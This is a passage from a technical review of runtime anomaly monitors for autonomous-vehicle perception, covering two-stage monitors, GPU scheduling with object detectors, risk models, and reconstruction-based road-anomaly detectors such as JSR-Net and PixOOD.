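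Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026) propose a monitor that would run only once or twice per second. It uses a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and outputs text, to look for hazards that depend on context, such as traffic lights carried on a truck. They argue that such hazards develop over seconds. The 16-bit version took 0.485 s on an RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card. At two checks per second, the longest delay would be about one second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 27 m. The repeated detections they recommend before an alarm would add to that delay.

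The detection results are a bigger problem than the delay. On driving videos, the 16-bit version found 77% of the hazards but also flagged 47% of the normal clips. An 8-bit version took longer, at 0.787 s, and a 4-bit version was slightly faster but found only 11% of the hazards. Runwal and colleagues conclude that their monitor meets its precision target of 80%, but it did so only on still images of road damage, and its precision on video was 38%.

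### A fast check on every frame and a slow one on a few

A two-stage monitor runs a cheap check on every frame and a costly model only on frames that the check flags. If the cheap check takes $C_1$, the costly model takes $C_2$ and a fraction $q$ of the frames reaches it, the utilisation is

$$U = f\,(C_1 + q\,C_2)$$

When the first stage takes 5 ms per frame, the second takes 100 ms, and 2% of frames reach the second, processing 30 camera frames per second uses 21% of one processor's time. Running the second-stage model on every frame would take three processors.

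*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built for a small drone. In the first stage, an object detector called OWL-ViT lists the objects in the camera image, and a small language model called MPNet turns this list into a vector. A program compares the vector with stored ones from ordinary flights and raises an alarm if none is similar enough. The second stage sends a description of the scene to a large language model in the cloud, which decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and where the drone should go.

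| Component | Mean time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT, on a Jetson AGX Orin | 25 ms | 2 ms |
| MPNet, on the Jetson | 28 ms | 5 ms |
| Mistral, a larger alternative to MPNet, on the Jetson | 320 ms | 80 ms |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, in the cloud | 3.10 s | 0.85 s |
| GPT-4, in the cloud | 18.88 s | 3.92 s |

The first stage can run 18.8 times per second, and the whole control program ran about 10 times per second. The drone used GPT-3.5 Turbo as its slow model. Sinha and colleagues sent the model 500 trial queries and set aside 4.3 s for each answer, which was the 95th percentile of the response times. No answer during the flights took longer.

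The flight controller constantly plans several escape routes. After a fast alarm, the drone follows a path that keeps all of them available until the language model's answer is due, which usually means slowing down. In 500 simulated scenarios with an assumed wait of up to 1.5 s, the drone always reached the landing area that the language model chose. A planner that prepared escape routes but ignored the wait succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that started planning only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%.

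This would be harder for a car. At 100 km/h it travels 119 m in 4.3 s, so it would have to start braking before the alarm was confirmed or dismissed. Braking at 4 m/s², it would have slowed to 38 km/h by then. Braking this hard for a false alarm may be acceptable once a month but not several times an hour, so the fast check also needs a very low false-alarm rate.

Sinha and colleagues' driving tests in CARLA suggest that their fast check is not accurate enough for this. With MPNet, it detected 69% of anomalies and flagged 5% of normal scenes. At ten checks per second, that is one false alarm every two seconds, while the slow model takes three seconds to respond. With Mistral, it detected 95% at the same false-alarm rate but took 320 ms per frame, which is too slow for ten checks per second. Both results relied on correct object lists instead of the detector's output, which was often wrong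 on CARLA's artificial images.

The slow model can dismiss false alarms, but it never runs on the anomalies that the fast check misses. *Cerberus* (2025), a two-stage video anomaly detector, plots this trade-off as the share of frames its filter removes against the share of anomalies that remain. *MoG-VLM* (Dawoud, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) uses motion in the picture to decide when to run a vision-language model. In a moving car the whole picture moves, so a motion trigger would first have to subtract the car's own movement.

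A second stage can also be far too slow for driving. The vision-language monitor in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026) has a median latency of 46.9 s on an H200, a data-centre processor, and takes more than 110 s in the slowest tenth of cases. A car at 100 km/h travels 1.3 km in 46.9 s, so a model this slow could only review recordings afterwards.

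For a VAE monitor, the encoder's latent score could serve as the fast check and a full reconstruction as the slow one. The processor load would then vary with driving conditions. In steady rain, the fast check would send nearly every frame to the slow one, and the 21% utilisation in the example above would rise to 315%. The slow check would therefore need the Duckiebot's rule of taking the newest frame and dropping the rest, and a fixed limit on its processor time so that it does not slow the perception network when conditions are already difficult.

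## A monitor and an object detector sharing one GPU

When a monitor and an object detector share a GPU, time spent running one is unavailable to the other. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, therefore chose the sizes of both networks together, for a simulated emergency-braking system on a Jetson Nano. Their best pair had a third of the calculated risk of the detector alone, without increasing GPU utilization. But the pair processed only four frames per second, and the risk figure depends on some doubtful assumptions.

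### How a monitor can make a vehicle less safe

With each new frame, the system decides whether to brake. It brakes if YOLOv7-tiny, a small and fast version of YOLO, detects a vehicle or pedestrian, or if the monitor flags the frame as novel.

Adding the monitor can do harm. It can delay the detector's result until it is too late to use. If the monitor misses its own deadline, it uses GPU time without providing any protection. When it raises a false alarm, the car brakes even though the road ahead is clear, and a vehicle behind may run into it.

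The two networks had to run on the GPU one after the other because the Nano does not support Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets several programs use a GPU at once. The monitor always ran first because the detector occupied the GPU for nearly the whole frame period, even with small images, and would rarely have left the monitor enough time. For example, if the deadline is 250 ms after the frame arrives and the monitor needs 30 ms, the detector has 220 ms left. A detector run of 235 ms would then miss the deadline, although it would have met it without the monitor.

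### Risk as probability times severity

Yuhas and Easwaran combined both kinds of failure in one number:

$$R = 3\,P(\text{missed hazard}) + 1\,P(\text{needless braking})$$

A missed hazard means an object is in view and the car does nothing. It has a severity of 3 because it can lead to a head-on collision. Needless braking means the car brakes with no object in view, and it has a severity of 1 because another vehicle may hit the car from behind.

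In the model, the system stops any run that passes its deadline, discards the work and takes no action. When the detector runs alone, a late result is therefore as bad as a missed object. With a monitor, the car misses a hazard only if each network is either wrong or late. But either network can also cause needless braking. Braking after a correct alarm about heavy rain counts as needless if no object is in view.

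The weights determine when an alarm is worthwhile. If the detector finds nothing in a frame but there is a probability $p$ that an object is there, the expected loss is $3p$ for doing nothing and $1 - p$ for braking. Braking is therefore better only if $p$ exceeds 25%.

If the detector is bad enough, even a monitor that raises alarms at random lowers the calculated risk. For example, suppose half of all frames contain an object, and the detector overlooks 20% of these objects and brakes on 5% of the empty frames. Its risk is 3 × 0.10 + 0.025, or 0.325. A monitor that raises an alarm on a random 30% of frames would cut missed objects from 10% of frames to 7%, but it would raise needless braking from 2.5% to about 17% and the risk to 0.378. If rain made the detector overlook 60% of the objects, the same monitor would lower the risk from 0.925 to 0.798.

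### Independence between networks and over time

The model assumes that, when both networks finish in time, their mistakes are independent. Yuhas and Easwaran justify this by training the monitor separately, but the same rain affects both networks. Suppose the detector misses an object on 25% of frames and the monitor raises no alarm on half of all frames. If their mistakes were independent, a missed object would go unflagged on 12.5% of frames. The true figure would be zero if the detector failed only in heavy rain and the monitor always flagged heavy rain. It would be 25% if the missed objects were all distant pedestrians in ordinary-looking frames that never triggered the monitor.

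The model also treats successive frames as independent, which Yuhas and Easwaran admit is unrealistic. If a detector had an independent 20% chance of missing a pedestrian in each frame, it would miss the same pedestrian four times in a row in only 0.16% of cases. In practice, whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame usually hides them in the next. Cheng (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, stresses the delay between the start of such a lasting failure and the alarm, because the car keeps moving and even full braking may come too late. The model calculates risk per frame, so it omits this delay. It also counts every alarm as avoiding the hazard, whatever the car's speed.

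### Choosing both networks together

The images came from 100 short drives through one town in the CARLA simulator. A program added artificial rain at ten strengths from 0 to 90%, using the same method as Yuhas and colleagues in their search for smaller input images. Both networks trained only on images with rain strengths of 0 and 10%. Stronger rain counted as novel because the detector's performance began to decline above 10%.

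Training both networks for every combination of sizes would have taken too long, so the designers used Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to a few trial designs, then uses it to estimate the risk of untried designs and the uncertainty of each estimate. Each round, it selects the design with the largest expected improvement. The program then trains and times both networks, tries the full range of alarm thresholds and adds the result to the model. The designers assigned an arbitrarily high risk to any design that kept the GPU busier than the detector alone did, to steer the search away from it. In 75% of repeated trials, the search found its best design within 30 rounds.

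The last column of the table multiplies the published utilisation by the frame period.

| Design | Detector input | Monitor input | Risk | Utilisation | GPU time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone, 4 frames per second | 192 × 192 | none | 0.6337 | 92.5% | 231 ms |
| Detector and β-VAE, 4 frames per second | 160 × 160 | 64 × 64 | 0.2104 | 92.3% | 231 ms |
| Detector and β-VAE, 3 frames per second | 384 × 384 | 16 × 16 | 0.2735 | 66.5% | 222 ms |
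| Detector and monitor, 5 frames per second | no feasible design | – | – | – | – |

The paper reports a risk reduction of 42.3%, which is the absolute difference between 0.6337 for the detector alone and 0.2104. The relative reduction is 67%.

The detector's image had 31% fewer pixels to make room for the monitor. Its confidence threshold was also lowered from 0.20 to 0.14, so it reported objects more readily. The best detector to run beside a monitor therefore differed from the best one to run alone, which is the main argument for designing the two together.

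The search could also choose a monitor that reconstructs the image, but the encoder-only β-VAE had a lower risk in every experiment. Yuhas and Easwaran attribute the difference to the reconstruction monitor's many missed deadlines. Since the monitor ran before the detector, its own execution time must often have exceeded the deadline.

The GPU times may explain why no design worked at five frames per second. The detector's image had almost six times as many pixels in the three-frame design as in the four-frame pair, yet the total time was about the same. Much of that time was probably fixed overhead, as in the earlier Jetson tests of the monitor alone, and shrinking the images cannot remove it. At five frames per second, the same utilisation limit would allow 185 ms per frame.

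The longer deadline at three frames per second did not lower the risk either. The four-frame pair would also have fitted within that deadline, with fewer late results, so a complete search should have found a risk close to 0.21. The gap of 0.06 probably comes mostly from random variation in training and an incomplete search. It gives a rough idea of how uncertain the other figures are.

### Needless braking in the best design

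Needless braking accounts for more than half of the best pair's remaining risk. Because it has a weight of 1, it must occur on 10.5% to 21% of frames. At four frames per second, that is one needless brake command every 1.2 to 2.4 s on average, which would make a car unusable.

The pair would still have an advantage if needless braking were rated as severe as the other failure. With both at a severity of 3, the pair's risk would be between 0.42 and 0.63, while the detector alone would have a risk of at least 0.63.

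A more serious problem is that braking on every frame might also score well. In the study, any vehicle or pedestrian in the image counts as a reason to brake, even a distant one in another lane. A car that always braked would never miss a hazard, so its risk would equal the share of frames without a vehicle or pedestrian. If more than 37% of frames contained one, constant braking would beat the detector alone, and above 79% it would also beat the detector and monitor together. The paper does not give the share of frames that contained one, and it could be high in a simulated town with added traffic.

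The printed formulas also favour the pair because they count every late result from the detector alone as a missed hazard, even if the frame was empty, but count a late result from the pair only if an object was in view. If 10% of results were late and half of those frames were empty, late results would add 0.30 to the risk of the detector alone and at most 0.15 to that of the pair.

The other detail concerns objects that the detector misses even though it finishes in time. The model should multiply the probability of such a miss by the probability that the monitor raises no alarm. The printed formula first subtracts from this second probability the probability that the monitor raises no alarm on frames where the detector is late. Since the monitor runs first, these two alarm probabilities should be nearly equal, so the result is close to zero however poor the detector is. The paper does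 not make clear whether its calculations used the formula as printed. If they did, 0.2104 leaves out most of the objects that both networks missed. Yuhas and Easwaran report that the pair's probability of missing a hazard was low and hardly changed with the sizes of the networks. Such an error could produce this pattern, but so could an effective monitor.

### Artificial rain

The study tested only one kind of novelty, rain. The β-VAE had 50 latent variables, but the monitor scored only the one that responded best to rain in the calibration images. The result is better evidence for adding a rain detector than for adding a general novelty monitor. A fallen tree might not change that variable, and an object detector trained only on vehicles and pedestrians would probably miss the tree too.

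The risk also depends on how often it rains. Eight of the ten rain strengths counted as novel, so if the test images were split evenly among the strengths, 80% showed novel conditions. The paper does not state how they were split. Heavy rain is much less common on real roads. In dry weather, the monitor would have little to detect but would still take GPU time on every frame, and the detector would still be working with a smaller image. The pair could then be worse than the detector alone, but the paper gives no separate risk for dry frames. Yuhas and Easwaran warn that their risk figures are valid only if unusual cases have the same distribution in the test data as on the road.

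### Four frames per second

The simulated camera recorded 30 frames per second, so the braking system would use about one frame in eight. If a pedestrian appears just after a processed frame, it may take up to 250 ms for the system to start on another frame, and the detector may take another 250 ms to process it. In that half second, a car travels 6.9 m at 50 km/h and 13.9 m at 100 km/h. The monitor runs before the detector, so its result arrives sooner.

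Reaching ten frames per second at the same utilisation would require hardware or software that ran both networks 2.5 times faster, and thirty frames per second would require 7.5 times faster. Such a speedup would not lower the risk model's estimate, because the model counts failures per frame and does not include the age of each result.

### The same conflict on a robot's CPU

In their 2022 Duckiebot demonstration, Yuhas and Easwaran ran the detector, the optical-flow monitor and the lane follower on the Jetson Nano's CPU. The detector and monitor networks used 8-bit arithmetic. On a clear track, the robot could reach the end without a false alarm. The monitor also protected the lane follower, which contains no neural network but can mistake stray lines in snow for road markings.

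Measured on their own, the lane follower took 40.1 ms on average and the detector took 163.4 ms with images 160 pixels wide. With the monitor's 53.3 ms, the three times add up to about 257 ms. The detector was fastest with 64-pixel images but made no correct detections at that size. The detector, which looked for the ducks that stood in for pedestrians, slowed down the most when all three programs ran together.

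A slower monitor was not necessarily better. The chosen version used flow fields of 60 × 80 pixels and had an F1 of 0.97. A version with fewer, larger flow fields took 58.1 ms and had an F1 of only 0.54, while the slowest candidate took 70.0 ms and reached 0.90. These scores come from the same eight videos used to choose the settings, so the 0.97 is probably too high.

The detector's 163 ms on the CPU is also surprisingly short. It later took 231 ms on the GPU with a somewhat larger image, which is nearly the same time per pixel. Neither study ran the detector on the GPU and the monitor on the CPU. That arrangement would end their competition for the GPU, although they would still share the board's 2 GB of memory.

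### Scheduling several networks on one GPU

If two networks take turns on a GPU, their order affects when each result is ready but not the total work. With a 30 ms monitor and a 190 ms detector, both results are ready after 220 ms in either order. If the monitor runs first, its result is ready after 30 ms instead of 220 ms.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *GCAPS* that the standard driver on newer Jetson boards gives each program equal, short slices of GPU time in turn, regardless of its priority. With slices of 2 ms, the monitor in the example would finish after about 60 ms instead of 30, and a third busy program would delay it to about 90 ms. Wang and colleagues changed the driver so that a high-priority program can interrupt the others on the GPU. CPU priorities alone could not achieve this in the tests of Liu and colleagues. Each switch between programs takes 50 to 750 microseconds,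 according to earlier measurements that Wang and colleagues cite.

*Unleashing the Power of Preemptive Priority-based Scheduling for Real-Time GPU Tasks* (2024) tested this kind of scheduling on a Jetson Xavier NX and an Orin Nano and found steadier response times for high-priority programs. Each test lasted 30 s, or 900 frames at 30 frames per second, which is too short to reveal delays that occur once in thousands of frames.

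Fixed priorities suit a system in which one program always matters most. *UrgenGo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks programs by how much spare time each has before its deadline. For example, a monitor that needs another 10 ms and has a deadline in 60 ms has 50 ms to spare. A detector that needs another 70 ms and has a deadline in 100 ms has 30 ms to spare, so it goes first. On a Jetson AGX Orin running ten chains of driving programs with deadlines of 60 or 120 ms, this method missed 7.8% of deadlines, compared with 29.9% for the standard scheduler. At ten frames per second, a 7.8% miss rate would still mean a late result every 1.3 s on average.

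Programs sharing a GPU can slow each other down even when one has priority, because they also compete for memory and caches. Zhu and colleagues found that running a 3D object detector on the same GPU raised a camera-based detector's 95th-percentile latency by 30%, even though the camera-based detector had the higher priority.

Another approach is to divide each network into stages and let an urgent network take over when a stage ends. If the 190 ms detector had four equal stages, an urgent monitor would wait at most 48 ms. *DARIS* (Babaei, 2025) tested such a scheduler on an RTX 2080 Ti, a desktop graphics card, with 50% more work than the card could normally handle. High-priority networks missed no deadlines in the main tests, and low-priority ones missed about 2% or fewer in the configurations with the highest throughput. The 2% figure excludes jobs that the scheduler rejected on arrival,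 and if the monitor had low priority, every rejected job would be an unchecked frame.

A low-priority monitor can also lose work it has already started. In *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (2026), the scheduler never interrupts networks with strict deadlines, but it can interrupt the others and discard their partial results. A monitor without a strict deadline could therefore use GPU time repeatedly without finishing a score.

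The two networks can process more frames in total only if they run at the same time, with one using the parts of the GPU that the other leaves idle. Bakita and Anderson (2025), in *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems*, found that an older YOLO network used only 40% of an RTX 2080 Ti's core groups on average. They built a tool that assigns each program its own core groups, so the programs can run together without competing for the same cores. The Jetson Nano's GPU has only one core group, so it cannot be divided this way.

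On newer Jetson boards, MPS lets programs share the GPU, but it separates them less strictly. Nvidia confirms in *GPU Isolation and MPS*, a discussion on its developer forum, that support began with CUDA 12.5, which is not available for the Nano. A user in the same discussion reports that MPS priorities did not work as expected on a Jetson Orin. Bakita and Anderson showed on a desktop card that MPS can put two programs, each limited to half the GPU, on the same half and leave the other idle. They also found that a fatal GPU error in one program can crash every program that shares MPS with it, so such an error in the detector could also stop the monitor.

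## Adding a reconstruction decoder to the perception network's encoder

The monitors described so far process each camera image from scratch, even though the perception network has already computed features from it. In a segmentation network, an encoder reduces the image to a stack of small feature maps, and a decoder turns those maps into labels. Engineers can attach a second decoder that rebuilds the image from the same feature maps and use its reconstruction error as the novelty score, so the monitor doesn't need its own encoder. Two published systems detect some kinds of novelty this way, but there is little evidence on how much time the design saves.

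This design cannot use a latent score, which measures how far the encoder's outputs are from a known prior, because segmentation training doesn't push the outputs towards one as VAE training does. The monitor has to either decode the features or compare them with features stored from familiar images.

### What sharing saves

Suppose a separate monitor has an encoder that takes a time $C_E$, a decoder that takes $C_D$ and a scoring step that takes $C_S$. It adds

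$$C_{\text{separate}} = C_E + C_D + C_S$$

to the processor's work for each frame. A shared monitor adds only

$$C_{\text{shared}} = C_{D'} + C_S$$

where $D'$ is the decoder attached to the perception network.

Cai and Koutsoukos's desktop timings give a rough example of the time this could save. Their perception network took 3.91 ms, and each VAE reconstruction took 3.74 ms, about 2.19 ms for the encoder and 1.55 ms for the decoder. With a separate monitor, the total is 7.65 ms per frame. If the same decoder could work from the perception network's features, the total would be 5.46 ms, and the time added by the monitor would fall by 59%.

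The example assumes that $D'$ is no slower than $D$, but it may be slower. A separate monitor can use a tiny image, such as the 29-pixel one that Yuhas and colleagues found, but a shared decoder starts from features of the perception network's larger image and usually rebuilds that image at full size.

### Predicting segmentation quality

In *Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation by a Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction Decoder* (2022), Bär, Klingner and colleagues attached a reconstruction decoder to SwiftNet18, a fast segmentation network with 11.8 million parameters. They trained SwiftNet18 on 2,975 street images from the Cityscapes dataset, froze all its weights, and trained the decoder on the same images. Freezing the weights guarantees that adding the decoder doesn't change the labels SwiftNet18 predicts.

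The best small decoder copies the design of SwiftNet's segmentation decoder but outputs three colour channels instead of class scores. It receives feature maps from earlier stages of the encoder through lateral connections. It has about 0.95 million parameters, or 8% of SwiftNet18's total. A decoder that mirrors the encoder has 11.17 million parameters and performed no better.

The small decoder has few parameters but nearly the same layers as the segmentation decoder, so it probably takes about as long to run. The paper gives no execution time for either.

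The monitor measures the reconstruction with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is

$$\text{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10}\left(\text{mean squared error}\right)$$

A fitted quadratic curve converts the PSNR into an estimate of the mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the total area they cover, and the mIoU is the average over all classes.

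To test the method, the researchers added random noise and adversarial changes at twelve strengths. On 441 Cityscapes images and their distorted copies, the correlation between PSNR and mIoU was 0.90, and the mIoU estimates were off by an average of 10.1 percentage points. On images from KITTI, another driving dataset, the correlation was 0.73 and the average error was 11.6 points. Refitting the curve on 50 labelled KITTI images reduced the error to 8.0 points.

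The overall correlation of 0.90 is misleadingly high because stronger distortion lowers both PSNR and mIoU. Bär and colleagues found the correlation rather low at any single distortion strength, and on undistorted Cityscapes images it was −0.01 for the chosen decoder. The monitor therefore measures how noisy an image is, but can't be used to predict which of two equally noisy images the network will label worse.

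When the dataset changed from undistorted Cityscapes images to undistorted KITTI images, the decoder's average reconstruction PSNR fell from 29.4 to 20.6 dB, and the average segmentation mIoU per image fell from 61% to 34%. The paper does not test unfamiliar objects on the road.

### Rebuilding only the road

*Road Anomaly Detection by Partial Image Reconstruction with Segmentation Coupling* (Vojir, Sipka and colleagues, 2021) presents JSR-Net, a monitor designed for those objects. It attaches to the last layer of the encoder in DeepLabV3, a larger segmentation network that again stays frozen. JSR-Net reduces the features to only four channels, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them.

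JSR-Net compares the two images with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which takes in brightness, contrast and local pattern within windows of 11 × 11 pixels and equals 1 for identical windows. Training rewards good reconstruction on the road and bad reconstruction everywhere else:

$$L_R = \frac{1}{2|M_r|}\sum_{M_r} \max(0,\, 1 - \text{SSIM} - \xi) + \frac{1}{2|M_a|}\sum_{M_a} \max(0,\, \text{SSIM} - \xi)$$

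Here $M_r$ is the set of road pixels, $M_a$ is the set of all other pixels, and $\xi$ is a tolerance of 0.001. The 2021 paper prints the two terms the other way round, and a later paper from the same group corrects this. Two small convolutional layers then combine the reconstruction error with the segmentation network's class scores and label each pixel "road" or "anomaly".

Training used Cityscapes images with random polygons pasted onto the road as artificial obstacles. Ordinary cars also count as "not road" in training, so a vehicle would have to use the segmentation labels to discard alarms about them.

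The table gives averages over four test sets, one of which is a subset of another. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against true-positive rate. The last column gives the share of ordinary road pixels flagged at the threshold that detects 95% of anomalous pixels.

| Version of JSR-Net | AP | False-positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation output alone | 31.9% | 71.5% |
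| Reconstruction error alone | 62.2% | 19.4% |
| Product of the two | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Trained combination | 82.9% | 5.1% |

A false-positive rate of 5.1% is still high for single pixels. If the road fills a third of a 1280 × 720 image, the monitor wrongly flags nearly 16,000 pixels per frame. Vojir and colleagues report false alarms on long cracks and lane markings, and weaker detection through dirty windows.

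JSR-Net's developers describe the added computation as minimal but publish no timing. Two of them, Vojíř and Matas, later timed it at 0.09 s per 1280 × 720 image on an RTX 2080 Ti desktop card in *Image-Consistent Detection of Road Anomalies as Unpredictable Patches* (2023). It was the fastest of the eight methods they timed. This conflicts with *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which lists JSR-Net among methods that tend to be too computationally demanding for real-time use. But 0.09 s per image is only about 11 frames per second, on a desktop card running nothing else.

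The 0.09 s presumably includes the segmentation network's running time, and the paper does not report the decoder's time separately. Comparing methods does not reveal it either, because the same table gives 0.47 s for a method that only reads the segmentation network's highest class probability. That step takes almost no time, so the methods must have used very different segmentation networks.

Based on the published layer sizes, JSR-Net's decoder needs roughly 21 billion multiply-adds for a 1280 × 720 image, assuming both convolutions in each of its four blocks have the stated number of channels. The complete encoder of the β-VAE monitor needs 1.17 billion for a 224 × 224 image. A monitor that shares the perception network's encoder therefore doesn't always need less computation than a separate one, although JSR-Net also locates the anomaly in the image, while the β-VAE gives only a single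 score.

### The limits of a four-channel bottleneck

JSR-Net did much worse on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, a later public benchmark for road anomaly detection. Its AP was 28.1% and its false-positive rate at 95% detection was 28.9%. Vojíř and Matas attribute this to the bottleneck being too simple to represent asphalt, gravel and cobblestones at once. Adding a second, much larger training set did not help.

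Their successor, DaCUP, keeps a frozen DeepLabV3 but replaces the bottleneck with a small network that learns to represent different road surfaces similarly. It also measures how much each image patch differs from the average road patch in the same frame. Finally, it erases suspicious regions, uses another generative network to fill them in from their surroundings, and checks whether the result resembles the original.

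On the same obstacle track, DaCUP reached an AP of 81.5% with a false-positive rate of 1.1%. It took 0.80 s per image, almost nine times as long as JSR-Net. DaCUP needs two further networks to fill in the erased regions and compare the result, and these probably account for much of the extra time.

In the paper's tests on a similar set of images, the new bottleneck raised AP from 61.3% to 63.0%, the distance from the average road patch raised it to 80.5%, and the filling step raised it to 86.1%. The largest gain came from the distance measure, which compares features directly without rebuilding any image.

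### What a shared encoder gives up

An encoder trained for segmentation can discard details that do not affect the labels, and those details may be what makes an image novel. This is less of a problem for a reconstruction monitor because it compares the rebuilt image with the original camera frame. If the encoder discards a sofa on the road, the decoder cannot reproduce it, and the reconstruction error rises in that part of the image.

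The encoder also discards familiar details, so the decoder reconstructs them with errors. In experiments by Bär and colleagues, a decoder that used only the encoder's final output had a PSNR of 21.5 dB on Cityscapes, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 brightness levels out of 255. Adding lateral connections reduced the error to between 6 and 7 levels. To be detected, a small unfamiliar object has to stand out from these errors.

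Lateral connections create the opposite risk because they pass fine detail from the early layers straight to the decoder, which may then reconstruct the sofa accurately while the segmentation network still labels it "road". JSR-Net reduces this risk with a narrow bottleneck and with training that penalizes accurate reconstruction outside the road.

A fault in the shared encoder also affects both outputs. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, for example, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) compiled an image encoder for 16-bit arithmetic on a Jetson AGX Orin. One of its operations became unstable, and its output no longer resembled the correct one, although the same code worked on a desktop card. A fault this severe would spoil the rebuilt images too, so a reconstruction monitor would probably flag every frame. Subtler faults could corrupt both outputs without raising the reconstruction error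 much. Sharing an encoder would therefore make the independence that Yuhas and Easwaran assumed in their risk model even harder to defend.

The monitor also cannot start until the encoder has finished, so it cannot run first, unlike the monitor in the braking system. If the perception network stops, the monitor stops too.

Retraining the perception network changes the features, so engineers have to retrain the decoder and set its threshold again. Bär and colleagues needed only 10 passes through the training images for the decoder, compared with 200 for SwiftNet18. The monitor may still behave differently after retraining. Vojir and colleagues trained JSR-Net on two versions of the same segmentation network. Average AP hardly changed (82.9% and 83.7%), but AP rose from 73.9% to 84.0% on one test set and fell from 85.5% to 78.3% on another. Some of this may be random variation between training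 runs, but a software update that improves the labels could still weaken the monitor for particular obstacles.

### Does a tied monitor predict errors better?

The usual defense of making a monitor depend on the perception network is that a monitor using the network's own features should respond to whatever disturbs those features, whereas a separate monitor flags unusual images whether or not the network can handle them. *Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) increases this dependence with a depth-estimating decoder, sharing more layers between segmentation and depth estimation to make their errors more alike. The sharing also saves computation.

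The reported results give this reply only limited support. In tests by Bär and colleagues, PSNR depended almost entirely on the strength of the distortion, while mIoU also depended on its type. A follow-up paper, *Improvements to Image Reconstruction-Based Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation* (Bär, Kusuma and Fingscheidt, 2023), made the predictions more accurate, but the highest correlation did not always give the best predictions.

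A separate autoencoder can also predict segmentation quality. In *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues (2020) trained one on the same images as the segmentation network and found that its PSNR was a good predictor. According to Bär and colleagues, this method works only for changes of domain and gives no estimate for single images.

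JSR-Net cut false positives from 19.4% to 5.1% by combining the reconstruction error with the segmentation output. But that gain came from the network's class scores, which a monitor with its own encoder could also use, so it doesn't show that sharing the encoder helps. Neither Bär and colleagues nor Vojir and colleagues report testing this directly by training the same monitor once on shared features and once with a separate encoder.

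*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor trained to recognise frames in which a frozen lidar-based object detector missed at least one road user ahead. Its AUROC was 0.704. A comparison with stored features from error-free frames reached 0.617, so training on actual mistakes helped. But to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor had to flag 76% of the others. Only about 18% of the flagged frames would then contain a miss, compared with 15% of all frames.

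### Scoring the features without a decoder

A program can score the features directly if they are already in memory. TRIM computes five statistics for each feature channel, such as the mean and the maximum, and passes the values from the last few frames to a small network. The statistics take less than 1 ms on an RTX 5090 desktop card and the small network takes 0.159 ms on a CPU, which is much faster than any reconstruction monitor in these studies.

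Yatbaz and colleagues got their best result from the early and middle layers. Adding a later layer lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.692, which fits the concern that later layers discard useful information. The detector worked on lidar data, so the result may not hold for cameras.

Simple statistics can also miss novelty that is obvious to a person. *TERMon* (2026) describes a monitor for an image classifier trained on CIFAR10, with house-number digits as the novel images. At a false-positive rate of 1%, eight statistics of the classifier's activations detected only 4.9% of the digits, and 232 statistics detected 5.4%. A simpler range check detected 13.6%, which could reveal a lasting change over many frames but is too low to rely on for a single frame. These figures do not show whether the information that distinguishes the digits was lost in the classifier or in the statistics.

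PixOOD keeps much more detail. It divides the image into patches, computes features for each with a frozen general-purpose encoder, and compares them with 1,000 stored examples for each of 19 classes. It flags a patch that fits none of the classes. de Martino and colleagues made it faster in two stages, with images 640 pixels wide:

| Version of PixOOD | Jetson AGX Orin | RTX 4060 desktop card |
|---|---|---|
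| Final scoring on the CPU | 234.7 ms | 106.0 ms |
| All scoring on the GPU | 62.1 ms | 22.8 ms |
| Compiled for the GPU (fastest reported) | 13.3 ms | 5.5 ms |

The scoring was the bottleneck. Moving it from the CPU to the GPU cut the time on the Orin by 74% and changed AP by less than 0.15%. Leaving out the decoder does not by itself make a monitor fast. Vojíř and Matas measured 15.46 s per image for another feature-based score, which uses the Mahalanobis distance. Some recent methods that avoid reconstruction are also slow. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports 183 ms per image for the RbA baseline on an A100, a data-centre card, and up to 367 ms with its own additions, which it still describes as suitable for real time.

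PixOOD's 13.3 ms includes its own encoder, so it is the time a separate monitor would take. If the perception network used the same encoder, the monitor would add less time, but the paper does not report timing for that setup.

On Lost and Found, a set of road images with small obstacles, PixOOD had an AP of 87.5% and a false-positive rate of 1.8% at 95% detection, compared with 79.4% and 3.6% for JSR-Net. But PixOOD's accuracy figures come from images 2,048 pixels wide, and its fast times come from images with about a tenth as many pixels, so the fast version would probably miss more of the small obstacles.

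Both results also count only pixels on the road and pavement. When de Martino and colleagues scored the whole image, PixOOD's AP fell from 87.5% to 0.2% and its false-positive rate rose to 70%. A vehicle would therefore have to restrict the monitor to the road region, which it would normally get from the segmentation network. If that network wrongly excludes an obstacle from the road region, the vehicle ignores the monitor's alarm there, even if the monitor has its own encoder.

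## Resynthesising the scene with a GAN

GAN resynthesis checks a segmentation network's labels by generating a street scene from them and comparing it with the camera frame. The generator receives only the finished labels, so it cannot reproduce an object that the segmentation network overlooked, whereas a decoder that rebuilds the frame from shared features can. The method is slow. SynBoost, its best-documented version, took 1.5 s per frame on a desktop graphics card. A lighter version took 175 ms but detected much less.

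### From labels back to an image

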